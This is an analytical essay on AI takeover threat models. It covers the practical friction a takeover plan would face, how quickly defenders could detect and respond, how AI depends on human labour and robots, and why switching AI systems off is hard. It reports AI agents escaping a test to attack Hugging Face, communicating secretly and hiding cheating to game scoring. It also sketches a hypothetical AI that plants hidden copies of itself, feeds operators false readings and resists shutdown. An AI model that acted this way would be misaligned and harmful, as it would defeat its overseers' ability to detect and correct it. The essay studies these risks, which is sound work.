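James Fodor thinks takeover scenarios skip over the practical difficulties. He examined essays by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and thinks all three assume too readily that an AI could speed up science, build new weapons and manipulate large groups of people.

He observes that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress, so more thinking may not produce proportionally more technology. Hardware also takes a long time to develop and build, even after the science is done. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

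Fodor also doubts that an AI could win lasting loyalty through text and video. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on him. Governments could freeze any money it relied on and blockade any territory it held. Fodor complains that scenario writers often define the AI as having the social skills it needs without explaining how it would learn them.

Fodor's doubt about AI's social skills looks weaker now that Hackenburg and colleagues have found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters, though winning an argument is easier than keeping a conspiracy together for years. His examples of the F-35 and the carrier are also exceptionally complex, and a plotter might manage with much simpler equipment. One reader replied to Fodor that a society of AI systems would think and communicate much faster than people, and so would accumulate ideas faster. The same reader agreed that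 the subject needs more study and said there is no general science of takeover.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly criticizes predictions set in "frictionless environments" such as spreadsheets and science fiction, and recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe.

### Karnofsky's scenario, step by step

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is a useful scenario to examine because it requires no exotic technology at the start. Human helpers rent servers and buy property for an AI headquarters that is safe from shutdown. Many AI systems then recruit more helpers, earn money, develop weapons, set up robots to make military equipment and break into computers around the world, until they can overpower everyone else. Karnofsky says more about these activities than about their timing, but each one still needs someone or something to carry it out.

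| Step | Whose cooperation it needs | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit helpers | The helpers | Reports from people who refuse |
| Set up the headquarters | Helpers, property sellers, server and power companies | Unusual payments or power use |
| Earn money by trading | A bank and a broker | Identity and tax checks |
| Develop weapons | Laboratory staff and suppliers | Suspicious orders, tests or accidents |
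| Make military equipment | Robot makers, builders and suppliers of parts | Construction, deliveries and finished weapons |
| Break into computers | Nobody, if the hacking works remotely | The intrusions themselves |
| Overpower everyone else | Nobody, if the equipment works unattended | The attack |

Five of the seven steps need people's cooperation, but most of those people would not have to know about the plan. Karnofsky points out that the headquarters would officially be human property, so the authorities would struggle to recognise the danger. This is plausible for the first three steps. A company that rents servers has little reason to question a customer who pays on time, and thousands of ordinary firms trade on financial markets.

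Obtaining weapons and military equipment is much harder to hide behind ordinary business. Few legal businesses make them, governments license those that do, and a factory takes time to build. These two steps therefore probably account for most of the delay and most of the visible signs.

An AI could avoid some of this by taking over existing machines. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI. The slow, visible work of building them would already be complete, and their owners would have paid for it. The AI would still have to break into the update system and keep the robots charged and repaired.

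### Defenders meet friction too

A visible sign helps only if someone who can act on it sees and understands it. Hackers spent months inside the Ukrainian power companies' networks before the 2015 blackout, and nobody stopped them. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without the knowledge of the people responsible for the agents.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a large group of its agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* says the attack went on for days without anyone knowing, until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives dates for what followed:

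| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |

OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it did not connect them with the attack until a week after it had ended. The delay arose largely because the evidence of the attack was at Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents.

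The agents also made detection harder by communicating secretly through message boards and covering up their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal. METR's investigation found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, and the agents were not attempting a takeover. A system with a more ambitious aim might hide more carefully, but OpenAI has since had reason to watch its agents more closely.

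Other intrusions took longer to become public. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty security tests, some of which dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the intrusions up to about four months after they happened, though Anthropic may have known earlier.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Vermeer takes such incidents as evidence that the danger lies with people who stop paying attention. Vermeer may be right about the cause, but detection remains a concern because defenders will also be distracted in future. Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity* that companies can still shut off a rogue system today, but that some experts worry later systems will resist.

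### Plan time and response time

Whether defenders succeed depends on a race. Let V be the time between the first sign that someone could notice and the point when nobody can reverse the outcome. Defenders then have to detect the plan, agree on a response and carry it out, and they succeed only if

detection time + agreement time + action time < V

The formula does not include the plan's total length. A plan that takes ten years but looks like ordinary business until its last week gives defenders one week. Friction that adds five years to the hidden part may give people more time to prepare general defences, but it does not increase V.

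Detection is partly a matter of luck. Suppose 1,000 suspicious reports arrive each month, one of them concerns the real plan, and investigators have time to check 100. They then have a 10% chance per month of finding it. If agreement and action together take R months, they must find it in the first V − R months. With a monthly chance of detection d, the chance of stopping the plan is

1 − (1 − d)^(V − R)

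as long as V is greater than R. If it isn't, the defenders are too late even if they detect the plan immediately.

| Months the plan is visible (V) | Months to agree and act (R) | Chance of stopping it, d = 10% | Chance of stopping it, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 6 | 47% | 74% |
| 18 | 13 | 41% | 67% |
| 18 | 6 | 72% | 93% |
| 36 | 13 | 91% | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that any response completed in time will work. In the model, the same friction can be decisive or useless depending on how quickly defenders respond. When the response takes 13 months and d is 10%, six extra months of visibility raise the defenders' chance of success from zero to 41%. Doubling the number of investigators would not have helped in the first row, because reaching agreement was the bottleneck.

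The Hugging Face attack would fall in that first row. It lasted about two days, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were involved. A gas-producing project like the one RAND imagined would probably be visible for years, so even slow governments might stop it.

AI could shorten V by helping an attacker work faster, and raise d by helping investigators read all 1,000 reports instead of 100. It would do less to help governments or companies with conflicting interests agree. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the capability to halt dangerous AI activities still has to be built.

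Some responses need no agreement. A bank can freeze an account within hours because a payment looks fraudulent, and a laboratory supplier can refuse a strange order, even if neither suspects an AI. At the Saudi petrochemical plant, the safety controllers stopped the process before anyone recognised the Triton attack. Such responses are quick, but each blocks only one route, and the planner may find another bank or supplier.

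A planner that realises it has been detected may also speed up. It would then have to skip tests, use unvetted helpers and act before its equipment was ready, so detection could make the plan less reliable even if nobody stopped it directly. But a rushed attempt could leave defenders less time than they expected, and even a failed one could do great harm.

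## How long the dependence on people would last

Most of the friction described so far exists because an AI system needs people to do physical work for it. If machines could do that work, the system would no longer have to persuade, pay or deceive anyone. Forecasts of when this could happen range from within five years to never.

### What AI systems need people for

A model runs on chips in a data centre, and the chips stop working without power. People run the power stations, repair the lines, deliver the fuel and replace failed parts. Running many more copies of the model eventually takes more chips. To make and house those chips, people have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build more data centres and power supplies. Machines do much of this work, but none of these stages runs for long without people.

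In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Cotra proposes "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. She means AI systems with enough robots, factories and power plants to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ability alone would not be enough, because a model that could run a power station might still fall short of the milestone if people had always run the stations themselves and had built too few robots to take over.

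AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, as RAND concluded, but they might be able to take over while still depending on people. Cotra thinks they could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them. Those people could go on strike or sabotage equipment, which would make the AI systems' control less secure. But they would have to act together, and AI systems that controlled their food and wages could punish them for trying.

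Dependence on people could also fade gradually. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross:

- Adequacy: machines can produce something without any people, however badly.
- Parity: removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because its tractors and combine harvesters would stand still without people. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy across the whole chain that produces chips and power. An AI system at that stage could survive without people, but its output would collapse if they disappeared, so it would have a strong reason to keep them working for longer.

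### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and gives a median of 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Part of their disagreement is about hands. Lee says dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it, because the human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Collier, who interviewed them, mentions roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors needed to record what a skilled hand feels. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by poor control than by poor bodies.

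Some people farm and weld with a split hook, a simple artificial hand with two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, which gives her view some support. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment for them, for example by fitting bigger knobs. Older equipment would be harder for these robots to work on, especially where a repairer has to reach behind a panel and work by feel.

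Lee gives more weight to the cost of keeping robots working. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch. They worked well and he expected them to spread everywhere, but they have not. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. Repair costs could also hold back other robots, though one that helps make scarce AI chips could earn far more than one that delivers lunch.

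Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot with most human abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion of them. Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if production of such robots were doubling every year. Lee agrees that growth in manufacturing becomes predictable once it starts, but doesn't think anyone can predict when the robots will be dependable enough to be worth mass-producing.

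Lee's main example is Waymo, the self-driving car company. About ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but the time it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. Lee expects other work to follow the same pattern, with a cheap specialised machine doing 95–99% of a job and a person carrying parts to it, unloading it or repairing it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together instead of one at a time.

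Cotra's forecast also relies on AI systems becoming much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. She allows for a route without ordinary robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find a route like this, but that it could take decades.

Lee's examples come from years when robots had much weaker AI. If poor control held them back, their slow progress is an unreliable guide to the next ten years. If the problem was instead that motors and joints wore out too quickly, better AI would help less, because someone would still have to design, test and manufacture better parts.

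### How many people would be enough

An AI system would gain much of the benefit of self-sufficiency if it needed only relatively few people. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and a few thousand people doing the rest. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

Lee thinks a few thousand people would be far too few, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there when the robots fail. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. He does not know whether the number needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

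Spreading production across many sites can increase the number of people still needed. Suppose there are 10,000 sites with 100 workers each, and robots come to do 99% of the work. If the remaining work could be divided evenly, it would occupy 10,000 people. But if every site needs someone present at all hours, and each person works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, 42,000 people are needed. Fewer might be needed if robot failures could wait a day for a repairer to travel to the site.

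Cotra cares how many people an AI system would need because, once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Ten million people could hardly keep a plot secret, so an AI system that depended on that many would have to rule openly or hide its purpose from nearly all of them. As the number falls, the system would depend less on the general public's cooperation and more on the loyalty of a few technicians. Cotra suggests that researchers map the whole chain and count the steps that still need people, but neither she nor Lee cites anyone who has done this.

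### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, describes how this dependence might end. It predicts three stages of physical production. AI systems would first direct human workers, then robots would replace the workers and build more robots, and finally very small machines would build almost anything that physics allows.

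Forethought thinks the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI systems would guide workers by camera, as Cotra also suggests. This might double the average worker's output, and better planning might triple the average firm's. The number of manual workers could also double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work. Multiplying these three gains gives twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

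The estimate is probably too high. Forethought bases the threefold gain on the gap between top firms and average ones, but top firms may also have better equipment, locations and staff, which advice alone cannot supply. If part of their lead comes from hiring better workers, the calculation counts that gain twice. There is also little evidence yet of a doubling from AI advice in practical work. In the trial with 153 laboratory novices, access to mid-2025 models had no clear benefit, though those models did not watch people work and correct them.

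In the robot stage, growth is self-reinforcing because robots can build the factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates how quickly the number of robots could double at first, assuming that AI can already control them as well as people control their own bodies. American manufacturing has physical capital worth about twice its annual output, so factories that made only more factories and machines could double that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

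Forethought's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive and slow to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human office work bring it back to about one year, which is Forethought's final estimate, although it says "a few years" at one point in an appendix.

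The five-month calculation leaves out repairs, which are central to Lee's argument. If the same robot needed $140,000 of repairs a year, it would take a year to pay for itself. If it needed $240,000 of repairs a year, it would never pay for itself, and a population of such robots could not grow by its own work.

Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, because products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. It thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before the doubling time halved, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a thousandfold increase (ten doublings), such as from 100,000 robots to 100 million.

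| Time for the first doubling | Total time at a constant pace | Total time if the doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10.8 years |
| 6 years | 60 years | 32 years |

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years from a prototype to at least 100 million robots is close to the figures in the top two rows, so he could accept much of Forethought's arithmetic. The calculation assumes that a robot worth copying already exists, but their timelines depend more on when one will.

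Acceleration would also stop, as Amdahl's law implies, if one essential input failed to become cheaper. Forethought acknowledges this risk. It bases its suggestion that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days on animals: rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in a few days. These animals show that physics allows fast reproduction, but not that anyone could design a factory that reproduces as quickly.

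### Robots in 2026

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts for the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The higher count comes from the research firm Counterpoint, which found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year. The article also cites a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Nearly all the robots came from China, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

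Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2026 by the end of September. If annual shipments kept quadrupling, they would exceed 100 million in about 2032. Lee said that rapid growth in humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, so these figures are some evidence against his view.

Shipment figures are weaker evidence of whether humanoid robots can replace workers. According to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), most of the growth in third-quarter shipments came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Customers of Unitree, the second largest, mostly buy small numbers for research and entertainment. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse robots are still at the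 proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Even if all 38,000 worked as well as people, they would replace less than 0.4% of a workforce of ten million, the low end of Cotra's guess for today's AI systems. The world also has millions of industrial robot arms, but most repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. People have to install them, supply them with parts and deal with anything unexpected.

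Shipment counts also don't show how often robots break down. ITHome notes that work in shops, where stock changes quickly and robots have to run all day, exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. AgiBot, the maker with the most robots to maintain, says it had built 20,000 humanoids by September. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the company sees long-term maintenance as an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype, which is also Lee's view.

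### Language models as robot drivers

A general language model that could operate many kinds of robot would not need a new control system for each one. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how close models from Anthropic and other companies are to doing this, using simulated robots for most tests and a real four-legged robot for some.

The models mostly failed when they had to control movements directly. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, models that moved a robot arm step by step succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up after a fall. The researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their responses, because a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models could produce less than one every two seconds. Without the pause, the models would have needed to respond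 at least 200 times faster.

On ten of the arm tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it had a simple aid, a marker it could move over the camera image to read the distance to that point. Language models also did much better when they supervised a program already trained to move the arm. But on familiar tasks, the program did better alone, because the models overruled it too often. On three new tasks where the program always failed, Mythos Preview succeeded a significant share of the time.

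On a real robot, every model failed to complete one loop of an office corridor. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until the researchers stopped it.

Models do better at programming robots. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, a newer Anthropic model. In less than ten minutes, it finished the four programming tasks that both teams had completed. The team that used an earlier Claude model had taken about three hours, and the team without AI had taken six. Opus 4.7 could also get the dog behind the ball but could not control the dog well enough to bring the ball back.

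The results support Cotra's view that control is improving quickly, but they don't test Lee's concerns about durability, and they provide little evidence about tasks that a system has not practised. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that robot-control models trained on large and varied datasets still fail at manipulation tasks they were not trained on, though some newer ones can work in unfamiliar kitchens.

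If language models do become good at operating robots, direct control could spread much faster than robot production. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, observes that a model running in a data centre could operate any robot with an internet connection, perhaps after only a software update. Slow responses and poor reliability remain obstacles, especially where mistakes are dangerous, but Isola suspects that developers will overcome them. Hackers could also get in through the same connection, including a hostile AI, which RAND warns could take over millions of robots.

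### Handing over control willingly

An AI system would not have to break into equipment that people put it in charge of. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's own view, predicts that people will hand over this control enthusiastically. Companies already connect models to the internet and let them run code because it saves money. The most capable system is also the most useful, so a system would probably already be running many parts of the economy by the time it was dangerous.

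The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading models. One has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows its model blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the model really is better than human traders, the careless firm makes more money, and its rivals have to copy it or lose business.

Competition would push firms to drop human checks only if unchecked mistakes cost less than the checks. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and other investors had to rescue it. Firms can therefore also fall behind competitors by trusting a machine too early. But firms learn from such losses to avoid systems that fail visibly. This would not help them distinguish a safe system from one that worked well for years while waiting for an opportunity to cause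 harm.

Deception could lead people to hand over more control to AI. Suppose an AI system that advises its own developer secretly breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself in their models. The companies think they are competing, and each deploys the robots its AI recommends, first in factories and then in armies. Once robots can run the economy, the system shows human operators false readings while it prepares to attack. Stuxnet similarly gave false readings to technicians at Natanz.

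The scenario could take 20 years, and automating the economy would be harder for the system than the attack. People would pay for the machines and install them, which removes much of the friction in Karnofsky's scenario. But the system would have to hide its copies from several companies and governments for all that time, and even Stuxnet was discovered.

### Agreeing to switch it off

MIRI expects people to miss their chance to take back control. Servers can be switched off, but someone has to persuade governments and companies to do it, and no authority has the trust of all sides. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in tribute. After people protested that this would disrupt production and endanger lives, President Hoover instead asked Americans to dim their lights for one minute.

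Switching off AI does more harm as people rely on it more. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means 100 more deaths a week. MIRI compares a wider shutdown to the Texas power failure of 2021, in which about 700 people died. Experts would also disagree about whether the danger was real. If a shutdown does 1% as much harm as the disaster it would prevent, anyone who puts the chance of disaster below 1% has a reason to oppose the shutdown, and those who want to keep using the system can always find such people.

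Governments can act more decisively than the Edison story suggests. In spring 2020, many closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of Covid-19. In June 2026, the AI Village lost one of its agents because of an American export control directive. But Covid-19 was already killing people when governments acted, and withdrawing one model is easy as long as customers can switch to another. Governments would have much less reason to agree on action against a hostile system that caused no visible harm.

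Robots would make a shutdown even harder. Alt and colleagues note that someone might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to switch the robots off. Owners could keep a permanent network connection for emergencies, but an attacker could use it too.

### Power without a plot

People could lose control even if no AI system were trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who will obey. As AI replaces people in each role, they lose the influence they had from being able to refuse.

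On this account, some of the friction people cause is a safeguard. Alt and colleagues give the example of a coup, which normally needs the support of many soldiers. If machines replaced most of them, a few commanders could be enough. Alt and colleagues also expect people to redesign buildings and workplaces around robots and to forget how to do the work themselves. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners still struggle to change decades later.

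Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give governments much more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise resistance. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that quotes their paper, argues that current technical plans for making AI safe would not be enough to prevent this, even if they all worked. A model that followed its owner's instructions perfectly could still replace the workers whose refusal might have restrained the owner.

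People with votes and property could stop the process by defending their position before they lose their economic value. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have considerable political power in many countries. But that power may depend on institutions that workers and soldiers still support, so it might not survive if nearly everyone did little paid work.

### How fast people are adopting AI

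In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it widely, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work instead of just replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can keep control by auditing and monitoring AI systems and limiting what those systems can do.

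Recent evidence fits their account fairly well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a test of realistic office tasks that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet Epoch AI says the economic effects of AI "remain muted". This may be partly because the test does not fully capture real jobs. Similarly, shipments of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in a year, but most factory and warehouse projects were still trials.

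The same figures also show adoption speeding up where the work suits the machines. ITHome reports that one pharmacy robot project has moved from trials to daily operation. Isola's account of control from a data centre also weakens the comparison with electricity, because a connected robot might need only new software, whereas a factory needed a new building to make good use of electric power. There are still few robots to connect, though, and better control would not give an existing robot arm new tools or a sense of touch.

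Cotra's forecast could hold even if the economy as a whole adopts AI slowly, because self-sufficient AI requires automated mines, power stations, chip factories and repair work, but not automated restaurants or schools. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, with regulation and other obstacles adding no more than a couple of years. That is plausible for the companies' own software work, which they can change quickly, but less certain for mines and power stations, which have many owners, old equipment and safety rules.

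MIRI's prediction that people will hand over control could still hold if they do it slowly. If the change takes 40 years, people will have more time to keep manual controls, train staff to work without AI and practise switching systems off. But these measures cost money every year, so a firm that pays for them will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, unless regulators or insurers require every firm to take them.
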